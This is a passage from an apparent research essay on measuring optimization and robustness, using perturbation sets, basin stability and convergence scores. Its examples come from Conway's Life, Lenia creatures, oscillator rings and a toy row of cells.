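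The minimal property distinguishes the eater from the block. If we place a block among 100 different arrangements of unchanging patterns that don't affect it, the 100 resulting boards never change, so the minimal property has 100 members. For the eater with 100 gliders, it has one member. But with only one context, it has one member for any pattern, because any single state on the run is enough.

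Krakovna and Kumar don't settle how to measure the size of a set of contexts or a property. They suggest counting members, counting live cells, measuring the rectangle around the live cells, or using the length of the shortest program that describes the set. Counting members fails on an infinite board, where a glider can start at infinitely many distances.

### Disturbances that start on the board

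Flint's perturbations come from outside while the system is running. In Krakovna and Kumar's definition, nothing outside the board changes it once it starts running, so any disturbance must arise from the starting state. For example, a context may contain a glider that will hit the pattern 200 steps later. They call this an *embedded* perturbation.

The block provides a small example. Suppose the context has a live cell in one of the positions in the fifth row of the table. In the first step, that cell dies and another comes alive against the side of the block. The board is then the same as if someone had added a live cell there after one step, and four steps later the board is empty.

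With this approach, there is no need to describe an experimenter who can break the rules. It also excludes some tests that Flint would allow. Instantiation always copies the agent in undamaged, so no context can begin with a block that has lost a cell. Likewise, a test of the robot in the valley could not include the flipped bit unless something in the robot's surroundings flipped it.

Krakovna and Kumar suspected that some outside interventions have no embedded equivalent, and Life's *Gardens of Eden* confirm this. A Garden of Eden is an arrangement of cells that no earlier state can lead to. A theorem that Edward Moore proved in 1962 guarantees that Life has them, according to *Problem*, a page in the online Life encyclopedia LifeWiki. An experimenter could draw one on the board in the middle of a run, but no choice of context could make it appear there.

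The same page records a more extreme case, which Ilkka Törmä and Ville Salo found in 2022. It is a stable configuration whose only predecessor is itself, so if it is on the board now, it was there at every earlier step. If it is damaged, it can never recover, because no other arrangement of those cells leads back to it. Like the capped bottle, it has a basin that contains only the target set.

The mask is used only to build the starting state, and it does not follow a moving glider. Once the board is running, it contains only live and dead cells, so to tell whether the agent has survived, we need some other way to recognize it.

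### Scoring recovery

In *Resilient Life*, Cika, Cohen and colleagues (2020) disturbed a large number of self-maintaining patterns by adding one or two live cells to each, or killing one or two of its own, and found that resilience is rare. Testing many patterns requires deciding what counts as the same pattern.

*Resilient Life* scores the results in three ways. The equality score measures whether the final pattern is identical to the original, the inclusion score whether it has become a larger pattern, and the cosine score how much the two overlap. For example, an extra cell at a block's corner turns the block into a boat, which fails on equality. But the boat has five cells, including three of the block's four, so by the usual formula its cosine score is 3/√(4 × 5), or about 0.67. An extra cell against the block's side destroys it, so the equality and cosine scores are both zero.

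Unchanging patterns that ranked high on one score rarely ranked high on another, and none was the most resilient to more than one kind of disturbance. The experiment therefore identifies the most robust pattern only for a given disturbance and score. Most patterns settled within two steps after a disturbance, as the block does when it heals or becomes a boat or a beehive. Symmetry didn't make patterns more resilient, but patterns with about half their cells live seemed more resilient.

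This fragility comes from Conway's particular rules. *Life-like* worlds use the same grid but change how many live neighbors a cell needs to come alive or survive. In one of them, a dead cell comes alive with exactly two live neighbors, and a live cell survives with two, three, four or five. *Computation with competing patterns in Life-like automaton* (2011) describes an unchanging 6-by-6-cell pattern in this world that no perturbation can destroy. Most random starts there grow without limit, but an arrangement of these patterns can contain the growth.

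### Whether any pattern survives every single flip

No pattern in Conway's Life is known to recover from every single-cell flip. One of Krakovna and Kumar's readers described finding one as an open problem in 2021. In March 2025, Vidunas and Vaicekauskas called a closely related question the foremost challenge of their version of Life. They looked for a nonempty pattern, or a group of patterns, that single flips can never turn into anything outside the group.

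This is an easier target than full recovery because a group may contain many patterns, and the two researchers treat a pattern as unchanged if it has only moved, turned or been mirrored. They searched small boards whose opposite edges join, from 5 × 5 to 10 × 10 cells, starting from the block and following the results of one flip after another. The empty board was the only pattern from which they found no escape. Larger boards have room for more complicated patterns, so this search doesn't rule out an inescapable group there.

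Two related problems were also still open in September 2026, according to LifeWiki. Conway asked in 1972 whether a finite pattern can have a central cell that never changes, whatever surrounds the pattern. The other problem is to find a finite pattern that destroys any single glider, from any direction, without lasting effects. LifeWiki's *Glider destruction* also listed this second problem as unsolved in September 2023. A solution to Conway's problem might be no more of an optimizing system than the bottle cap, because a cell that never changes has nothing to recover from. A solution to the glider problem would be a much better version of the eater.

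Small patterns are unlikely to be robust to perturbation. In *Unproven conjectures*, a thread on a forum about Life, PK22 (2025) reported a computer search which found that one or two gliders can destroy every strict still life of up to 21 live cells. A *still life* is an unchanging pattern, and a strict one doesn't divide into independent still lifes. PK22 then proposed an 80-cell pattern that seemed to withstand two gliders, but about a month later another member posted a pair of gliders that destroyed it.

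A larger pattern might succeed by repairing itself. The reader who described the open problem suggested a wall that collapses in the same way wherever a glider hits it. The collapse would trigger machinery inside to clear the debris and build a new wall. The repair would be so slow that a second glider might destroy the pattern even if it arrived a million steps later. The reader thought a colony of self-copying patterns was more promising. If one copy met something it couldn't handle, it would explode, and its neighbors would build a replacement. Existing methods for clearing debris don't work on every arrangement, but each copy would only have to succeed often enough for the colony to grow.

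### Moving patterns in Lenia

*Lenia* is a continuous version of Life in which each cell holds a number from 0 to 1. At every step, a growth rule raises or lowers each cell's value according to a weighted average of the cells around it. Some starting states settle into smooth, moving shapes, which researchers call creatures.

Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, tested four of them in environments with hidden regions. The rule leaves hidden cells out of every average and divides by the visible cells' total weight. For example, if hidden cells carry a quarter of the weight and the visible ones contribute 0.15, the new average is 0.15/0.75, or 0.2. This would also be the average if the hidden cells resembled the visible ones.

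As long as a hidden region is present, it changes how nearby cells develop. Like the weather around the heated house, it counts as a perturbation only if we include it in the state.

The researchers placed each of the four creatures in the middle of ten environments, facing each of 360 directions, and ran it for up to 2,000 steps, for a total of 14,400 runs. Three of the creatures tended to turn away from the hidden regions, although nobody had designed them to. O2u, also known as the Orbium, survived longest on average. S1s survived for the shortest time and died when it met a hidden region.

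To decide whether a creature had recovered, the researchers sorted its cell values from highest to lowest and calculated the average difference between corresponding entries in this list and a typical list for that creature. Undisturbed creatures also vary a little, so the researchers set the limit at the largest difference they found in 5,400 snapshots of each. A creature had recovered once its average difference over five consecutive steps was below this limit. Sorting discards the positions of the cells, so a scrambled creature with the same values would also pass, but the researchers report that the measure reliably separates intact creatures from dead, exploded and transformed ones.

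In a second experiment, they permanently hid a 3 × 3 patch at each point of a creature's body in turn. Creatures turned away from patches on their left or right side. For the Orbium, patches from the center of the front edge into the core were fatal, while some patches just ahead of the fatal area turned it almost all the way around. S1s died from patches along most of its front, so it had little chance to turn before a hidden region killed it.

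No patch killed the creature K6s, though some made it explode or change into something else. Several patches could kill the Orbium, yet it lasted longer than K6s in the ten environments. K6s turned only slightly when disturbed and often traveled along the edge of a hidden region, where the Orbium would have turned away. Ranking the two by how many patches kill them would therefore give the wrong order for survival among obstacles.

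The Orbium's success also depends on leaving its direction out of the target set. If the target were "an intact Orbium on its original course", every turn that saved it would count as a failure, as a change of course does for Flint's satellite. Cool and colleagues call direction a *free variable* because the creature can change it and still be the same creature. Large turns happened only during long recoveries in which the creature's shape became badly distorted, so the disturbances that turned it most also came close to killing it.

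Cool and colleagues suggest that the creature's goal, if it has one, is to keep its shape, and that it avoids hidden regions as a consequence. They discuss Francis Heylighen's theory that a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances don't push it out of its basin. Heylighen excludes the ball in a bowl by requiring a system to be far from equilibrium, which in physics means that a flow of energy keeps it going. Lenia has no energy, so this requirement would exclude its creatures too. Cool and colleagues would prefer to place balls, creatures and people on one scale, according to the shape of their basins.

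The experiments cover only part of those basins. Cool and colleagues disturbed the creatures only by hiding cells, so they reached only the states that hiding cells can produce, which they call a *cognitive basin*. They tested four creatures with patches of one size, and no computer could map a whole basin because Lenia has too many possible states. An Orbium that turns away from a hidden region might still die if someone changed the values of a few of its cells.

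## How the choice of perturbations acts as a baseline

In each of these cases, the law of motion stayed the same, but the result of the test depended on which disturbances someone counted: the range of the overwritten values for the square-root program, the weather for the heater left on, and the contexts and the mask for the block in Life.

### Disturbing a system means starting it elsewhere

A reviewer of Flint's essay pointed out that the words "despite perturbations" in the definition are redundant, since a system that remains in its basin after a perturbation still tends toward the target. This is correct in a deterministic world, because a perturbed state is just another starting state. The perturbation set is therefore a list of starting states, with a probability for each if we want a score.

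A simple example is a row of 16 cells, numbered 0 to 15, with a marker on one of them. From cells 1 to 11, the marker moves one cell toward 0 at every step. On cell 0 and cells 12 to 15, it stays put. If the target is cell 0, the basin contains cells 0 to 11.

Suppose someone pushes the marker three cells away from 0. A marker resting on 0 lands on 3 and returns in three steps. But if the pushes come one step apart, the marker moves back only one cell between them. The first five pushes leave it on 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and the sixth puts it on 13, where it stays. The reviewer's point still holds, because the sixth push took the marker out of its basin. But the marker can recover from a single push and still fail to recover from a quick series of them, so a perturbation set has to include how often the perturbations come.

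*Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) examines how rare large perturbations must be for the recovery rate from one to predict what happens under many. If the system has enough time to settle between perturbations, the recovery probabilities multiply. A system that recovers from 99 percent of perturbations then stays in its basin through 100 of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

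### A score for convergence

Flint wants the target to be small compared with the basin, and we can turn this into a number. Pick a starting state at random from the perturbation set. Let R be the probability that the system reaches the target from there in the time allowed, and let s be the probability that it starts in the target. Then

score = log₂(R / s).

The score is the number of times the law of motion doubles the chance of finding the system in the target. The table gives the score for a run of 12 steps, long enough for a marker that starts on cell 11 to reach the target.

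| Starting cells counted | R | s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 12/16 | 1/16 | log₂ 12, or 3.6 bits |
| 0 to 11 | 1 | 1/12 | log₂ 12, or 3.6 bits |
| 0 to 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| 12 to 15 | 0 | 0 | None, because the marker never arrives |
| 5 only | 1 | 0 | None, because 1/0 isn't finite |

The baseline is s, the probability that the marker would be on the target if it stayed where the perturbation put it instead of following the law of motion. When the marker reaches the target from every starting point, R is 1 and the score is −log₂ s, which is Yudkowsky's formula with the set of perturbations as the default distribution.

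This baseline freezes the marker, like the version of the windy door in which the hand stays where it is. We could instead scramble the marker, so that without the law of motion it would be equally likely to land on any of the 16 cells. Then s is 1/16 regardless of which starts we count. The score for all 16 cells is still 3.6 bits, but the score for cells 0 to 3 rises from 2 bits to 4.

The last row of the table shows the problem of the single history again. Someone who watches one marker go from 5 to 0 has no trajectory from a second start to compare it with. Scrambling gives this trajectory a finite score of 4 bits, but only by including cells the marker could have occupied but didn't.

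The first two rows show a defect in the score. Counting the four stuck cells lowers R and s by the same factor, so the score doesn't change. If we added another 1,000 stuck cells, the marker would reach the target from only 1.2 percent of the starts, but the score would still be 3.6 bits. The score only measures how small the target is relative to the set of starts that reach it, so we have to report the recovery rate R separately.

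The score also depends on the time allowed. In a run of 3 steps, only markers from cells 0 to 3 arrive, and the score for all 16 cells falls to 2 bits. The probability of each disturbance can lower the score too. If half of the disturbances leave the marker on 0 and the rest move it to one of the other 15 cells at random, R is about 0.87 and s is 0.5, which gives only 0.8 bits.

### Subtracting what the system usually does

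Altair proposed a measure that also uses a set of starting states, but for the opposite purpose. He ranks the states, scores each one in bits using Yudkowsky's formula, and measures how much a trajectory gains as it moves up the ranking. Since some systems move up from almost any starting state, he subtracts the average gain over a set of starting states. He calls the result *counterfactual optimization*.

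We rank the cells by how close they are to 0 and give each the same probability. Six of the 16 cells are at least as close to 0 as cell 5, so cell 5 scores −log₂(6/16), or 1.42 bits. Cell 0 scores 4 bits. A marker that moves from cell 5 to cell 0 therefore gains 2.58 bits, and the table shows how much of this gain remains after the subtraction.

| Starting cells averaged over | Average gain | Counterfactual optimization from cell 5 |
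|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 1.80 | 0.78 |
| 0 to 11 | 2.40 | 0.18 |
| 0 to 3 | 1.15 | 1.44 |
| 12 to 15 | 0 | 2.58 |
| 5 only | 2.58 | 0 |

Flint counts it as evidence of optimization that markers from cells 0 to 11 all end up on 0, while Altair treats this as the system's ordinary behavior and subtracts it. The marker from cell 5 looks most impressive when compared with markers from the four stuck cells, which don't converge, and least impressive when compared with a copy of itself.

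The two measures suit different questions. Altair's identifies trajectories that do better than the system usually does. It can't show whether the system as a whole optimizes, because the results for all the starts in the set always average to zero. When we average over all 16 cells, it also gives −1.8 bits both to a marker that starts on the target and to one stuck on cell 15, because neither gains anything.

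Altair suggested that measures like this would help with bottle caps. This surprised one reader, who had thought a cap fails to be an optimizer because it stops keeping the water in when its surroundings change. Averaging over starting points doesn't capture that kind of robustness.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* considers using counterfactual optimization to compare agents in the same environment. If the baseline average we subtract is the same for every agent, it cancels out, and the best agent is the one with the highest expected score at the chosen time. So this baseline can affect whether we call an agent an optimizer, but not which of two agents did better.

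The default probabilities can even change which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent gets the marker to cell 0 or cell 2 with equal chances, while another gets it to cell 1 nine times in ten and otherwise to cell 3. A ranking of the cells isn't enough to compare the agents. If all 16 cells are equally likely by default, the first agent averages 3.2 bits and the second 2.9. If the default probabilities are instead 20 percent for cell 0, 60 percent for cell 2 and 1 percent each for cells 1 and 3, reaching cell 2 is worth very little, and the first agent averages 1.3 bits and the second 2.1.

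### Variables that reset to zero

One of Flint's readers worried that the definition depends too much on how we describe the state. We could give any system extra variables that do nothing except return to zero after every step. The basin would then include every combination of their values, while the target would stay the same size.

Suppose we add ten bits to the row of cells. Nothing else depends on them, and the law of motion sets them all to 0 at each step. There are now 16 × 2¹⁰, or 16,384, states. The basin contains 12,288 of them, and the target contains one, with the marker at cell 0 and all ten bits at 0. The score rises from 3.6 bits to 13.6, and each further bit would raise it by one more, although the marker moves exactly as it did before.

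We can remove the extra ten bits by leaving the new variables out of the target, which then contains 1,024 states instead of one, or by counting only perturbations that move the marker and leave the variables at zero. Either way, someone has to decide that only the marker matters.

It would be better to measure how much the variables contribute by scoring a second system in which they still reset but the marker never moves. This system scores 10 bits, and subtracting those from the first system's score leaves the original 3.6. But the second system is the first with part of its law of motion removed, so the correction is a removal counterfactual.

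The reader suggested using the simplest adequate description of the system, which would leave out variables that nothing else in the system depends on. The reader still expected the result to depend on the observer, and doubted that different observers' scores would always agree to within a constant factor. Real systems also have many variables that are neither useless nor central. For example, a room with a thermostat may also have a door with a spring closer, and whether the target includes the door being closed depends on the observer.

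### Basin stability

Scientists who study power grids, climate and the brain have a measure that is close to R. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, defined *basin stability* as the share of a chosen region of states that lies in the basin. If the basin is B and the region is Q,

basin stability = volume of the part of B inside Q / volume of Q.

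For cell 0, with the whole row as the region, this is 12/16, or 75 percent.

One example is a simple model of the Amazon rainforest. Trees bring water up from the soil and release it into the air, which increases rainfall, so in a dry region forest can grow only where there is already enough forest. Suppose the forest settles at 80 percent cover and dies out if its cover falls below 30 percent. If Q runs from no cover to full cover, the basin stability of the forest is 70 percent. If the climate then gets drier and the critical level rises to 70 percent, basin stability falls to 30 percent. But a forest that loses 5 percentage points of cover recovers equally fast in both climates, so testing only small disturbances would show no difference between them.

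Small and large disturbances gave opposite rankings in another experiment by Menck and colleagues, who simulated networks of 100 oscillators that can fall into a common rhythm. The networks ranged from regular ones, in which each oscillator is linked to its neighbors, to random ones. As the links become more random, the common rhythm becomes easier to stabilize by the usual criterion, which concerns very small disturbances, but much less stable as measured by basin stability.

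The region Q can be chosen partly for statistical reasons. Menck and colleagues recommend a region in which basin stability is usually above one-sixth, because 500 trials give a poor estimate of anything smaller. This criterion is sensible for a simulation, but it is unrelated to which disturbances a network will meet. However, they repeated the calculation with other regions, including a smaller one, and found the same pattern.

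They also describe basin stability as a property of the system that contains no information about perturbations, and suggest that others combine it with a non-uniform distribution of perturbations. But treating every state in Q as equally likely, and every state outside Q as impossible, is already an assumption about perturbations.

Later work put that assumption into the formula. In the version that Mitra, Choudhary and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-node basin stability in complex dynamical networks*, use,

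S = ∫ χ(x) ρ(x) dx.

Here χ(x) is 1 if the state x is in the basin and 0 otherwise, and ρ(x) is the probability density of the states to which a large perturbation may push the system. Schultz, Menck and colleagues write in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) that this distribution "encodes our knowledge" of how likely the relevant perturbations are.

So the observer's beliefs matter again, as they did with the tidying robot, but now they are about how often perturbations happen, not how the room would have looked without the robot. An engineer who uses ρ needs to know how often faults of various sizes hit the grid, and can look this up in the grid's records.

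Mitra and colleagues note that basin stability generally falls drastically as the region grows. It also depends on how many parts of a network the disturbance hits. They use two oscillators to illustrate a disturbance that hits only one part. If the first oscillator can be pushed anywhere from 0 to 4, and the pair gets back in step only when the first lands between 1 and 3, the recovery rate is one-half. If ten oscillators each had to land in the safe half of their own range, the rate would be 1 in 1,024.

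### The smallest harmful kick

We could avoid probabilities by measuring only the strength of the weakest perturbation that takes the system out of its basin. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* proposes this measure. It suits a bulletproof vest, because the buyer wants to know what the vest will certainly stop. For a marker on cell 0, the threshold is a push of 12 cells.

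This replaces the choice of probabilities with a choice of how to measure size. The ball in the two-valley landscape reaches the crest if someone moves it by 1 meter or kicks it at 0.71 meters per second. The kick looks smaller than the move until we express it as about 43 meters per minute. To compare the two, we have to decide what change in speed counts as equal to a given change in position.

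The size of the smallest perturbation that pushes a system out of its basin may also be a poor guide to how the system handles ordinary perturbations. When a system has many variables, only a few directions lead out of the basin at just above that size, and a random perturbation will almost certainly miss them. An opponent who knew the system could aim for them, so the same system may be very robust to accidents but easy to sabotage.

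Which direction of kick counts as more dangerous can depend on whether we measure the share of kicks a system recovers from, called basin stability, or the size of the weakest kick that disrupts it. For a pendulum under a steady outside force, the paper calculates basin stability separately for positive and negative kicks. At every strength of the force, the pendulum recovers from a larger share of the negative kicks than of the positive ones. But once the force is strong enough, the weakest kick that disrupts the pendulum is a negative one.

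### Basins with tentacles

In systems with many variables, most of a basin can lie far from the target, which makes all of these measures harder to interpret. If a basin were compact, like the valley around the ball, the system would recover from every disturbance up to a certain size and from few larger ones.

Zhang and Strogatz (2021), in *Basins with Tentacles*, studied a ring of 83 oscillators, which we can picture as clocks with one hand each. Every clock turns its hand toward those of its two neighbors. If θᵢ is the angle of the hand on clock i, it changes at the rate

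dθᵢ/dt = sin(θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ) + sin(θᵢ₋₁ − θᵢ).

The hands may all settle pointing the same way, or each may settle turned a little further than the one before it, so that together they make one or more full turns around the ring. Arrangements with up to 20 turns in either direction are stable, which gives 41 possible targets, including the one in which all the hands point the same way.

Researchers had measured the basins of such arrangements in two ways and got different answers. One group started the ring from random states and counted how often it ended up in each arrangement. They found that the basin size for an arrangement with q turns was proportional to e^(−kq²), where k is a constant. Another group calculated the distance from each arrangement to the nearest point on the edge of its basin and treated the basin as a cube of that size, with one dimension for each oscillator. This gave e^(−4|q|)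 for large rings.

Zhang and Strogatz repeated both kinds of measurement. They moved away from each arrangement in 1,000 random directions and recorded the distance at which they first left its basin. They also recorded how far each random start had been from the arrangement it eventually reached. The two sets of distances hardly overlapped. Cubes based on the first exits would together fill no more than about 10⁻³⁴ of the state space, so nearly all of each basin lies outside them, and the first group had been right about the volume. Zhang and Strogatz compare a basin to an octopus, with long tentacles that contain almost all the volume and a small round head near the arrangement, which is the part the second group had measured.

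This is less surprising given how few basins there are. If every basin fitted into a cube half as wide as the state space, filling the space would take at least 2⁸³ basins, or about 10²⁵. The ring has only 41 stable arrangements, so at least some of their basins must extend much further.

A larger disturbance therefore isn't always worse. Zhang and Strogatz turned every hand by a random angle up to some limit and gradually raised the limit. The chance of returning to the original arrangement fell until the limit reached about 80 percent of a half turn, then stopped falling while still above zero. When pushed further in a single direction, the ring could leave the basin and then re-enter it.

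I hesitate to call those distant returns recovery. When the perturbation limit is a half turn either way, the disturbed state is completely random, so the chance of returning to the original arrangement is just its basin's share of all states. The ring would be as likely to reach that arrangement if it had never been in it.

Groisman (2026) proved in *The tentacles landscape* that basins have this octopus shape for rings with a related family of couplings. The theorem lets us calculate three distances for a ring of 10,000 clocks, all measured from the target state in which the hands agree. The nearest point outside the basin is about 2.2 units away, a typical straight path first leaves the basin after about 52 units, and a typical state in the basin is about 181 units away. Estimates of the basin's width would therefore differ greatly depending on whether someone looked for the weakest kick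 that prevents recovery, tried kicks in random directions, or started from random states.

Conversely, a target can survive small perturbations even though random starts almost never reach it. In *Rare but stable*, Tchinda Djeudjo, O'Keeffe and Carletti (2026) studied a model of *swarmalators*, which are oscillators that also move and influence each other's positions. They found families of stable patterns that had gone unnoticed because researchers nearly always start such models at random. A million random starts for each system size reached none of them. But when they started the system in one of these patterns and slightly shifted every position and phase, the pattern survived. A pattern with ten twists survived random shifts of up to about 0.046 radians, or 2.6 degrees.

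So the patterns score almost zero with one perturbation set and pass with the other. But most of them are only neutrally stable. Like a satellite after a nudge, a disturbed pattern doesn't return exactly to where it was, and it counts as surviving because it still looks enough like the original. The limit of 2.6 degrees depends on how much blurring the experimenters accept. Most of the blur is never removed, so four kicks of 1.3 degrees should do roughly as much damage as one of 2.6 degrees, however long the system rests between them. I think that, by Flint's definition, such a pattern tolerates small kicks but doesn't recover from them.

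### What the impossibility result rules out

If every score depends on a baseline, perhaps there is something wrong with the whole idea of a score. *Optimisation Measures*, a 2023 sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, contains an impossibility result that may seem to support this. It concerns measures that take three things as given: a default distribution over outcomes, the distribution that an action achieves, and a utility function. It lists six requirements for such a measure:

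- Small changes in what we put in make only small changes in the score.
- Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number makes no difference.
- Adding the same number to all the utilities makes no difference.
- The score is zero if expected utility is the same as under the default.
- Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
- The score of a gamble is the average of the scores of its outcomes.

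The only measures that meet all six requirements are versions of expected utility. The sixth requires the measure to give each outcome a number and average these numbers. The fifth requires the averages to rank all gambles in the same order as expected utility does. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that the numbers are the original utilities with a different unit and zero point. The fourth requirement sets the zero point at the default's expected utility.

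Expected utility satisfies the first six requirements, so the result is an impossibility only with the seventh, informal requirement that the measure be interesting and not just repeat expected utility.

To apply such a measure to the row of cells, we can let utility fall by 1 for each cell of distance from 0 and take the default to be that the marker stays where it started. The score is the average gain in utility over this default, divided by the 15 cells between best and worst. Over all 16 starts, the average distance falls from 7.5 cells to about 3.4, for a score of 0.28. Over cells 0 to 3, the score is 0.1. The single start at cell 5 scores 0.33, which is finite because this measure subtracts the baseline instead of dividing by it. But the score still depends on which starts we count, and the theorem takes the default distribution as given, so it doesn't help us choose one.

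It also doesn't rule out the convergence score, which doesn't meet the last requirement. An equal mix of certain success and certain failure has a convergence score one bit lower than that of certain success, whereas the average of the two separate scores is minus infinity. Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over outcomes, meets the last requirement but not the first, fourth or fifth.

Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that gives up only the last requirement. It is the smallest change to the default distribution that would be enough to do as well as the system did. The size of the change is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure in bits of how far one distribution is from another. If all we care about is reaching the target, it equals

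R log₂(R / s) + (1 − R) log₂((1 − R) / (1 − s)).

When the system always reaches the target, this score equals the convergence score, so cells 0 to 3 still get 2 bits. The full set of 16 cells gets 2.2 bits instead of 3.6 because four of them fail. Adding 1,000 more stuck cells lowers the score to 0.03 bits, while the convergence score stays at 3.6. I think this makes it the better score for Flint's purposes, but it still depends on s, which comes from the perturbation set.

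### Why perturbations make a better baseline

The perturbation test still uses a baseline, but one that is easier to state and check than what would have happened without the optimizer, because the law of motion determines everything after the starting state. The row of cells contains no agents, which made no difference to the calculations.

We can also run the comparison as a series of trials. Schultz and colleagues describe a simulation procedure that draws starting states at random from the perturbation distribution, follows each until it is clear where it ends up, and divides the number that reach the target by the number of trials. With 500 trials on the row of cells, we would expect about 375 arrivals, give or take 10. The standard error with 500 trials is at most about 2 percentage points, however many variables the state has. This is why the first group could measure the clock basins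 without mapping them.

If a system recovers from one disturbance in a million, we need about a million trials to see it recover once. Trials can also be unreliable when basins are so finely mixed that every state in one has states from another arbitrarily close to it. When Schultz and colleagues tested a mathematical example of this, their estimates varied by up to 50 percent depending on how precisely the computer rounded its numbers. Each state still has exactly one future under the law of motion, but nobody can specify the state precisely enough to predict which.

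A defender of the removal counterfactual could reply that it can also be tested in trials, as in the experiment with two messy rooms. But setting up the room without the robot means choosing a starting state, as in any other trial. The removal counterfactual is then as clear as the perturbation test because removing the robot has become a perturbation.

Exchanging lists of perturbations can also help people who disagree. The two groups who studied the clocks had contradictory results about volume, and Zhang and Strogatz could run both kinds of test on the same equations to see what each had measured. An engineer who doesn't know which disturbances to expect can similarly repeat the test with several perturbation sets. If one design recovers more often with all of them, the choice of set doesn't affect the comparison. If the order changes, as it did for the ball with and without a robot when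 kicks made up about 77 percent of the disturbances, the engineer at least knows which fact about the world to find out.
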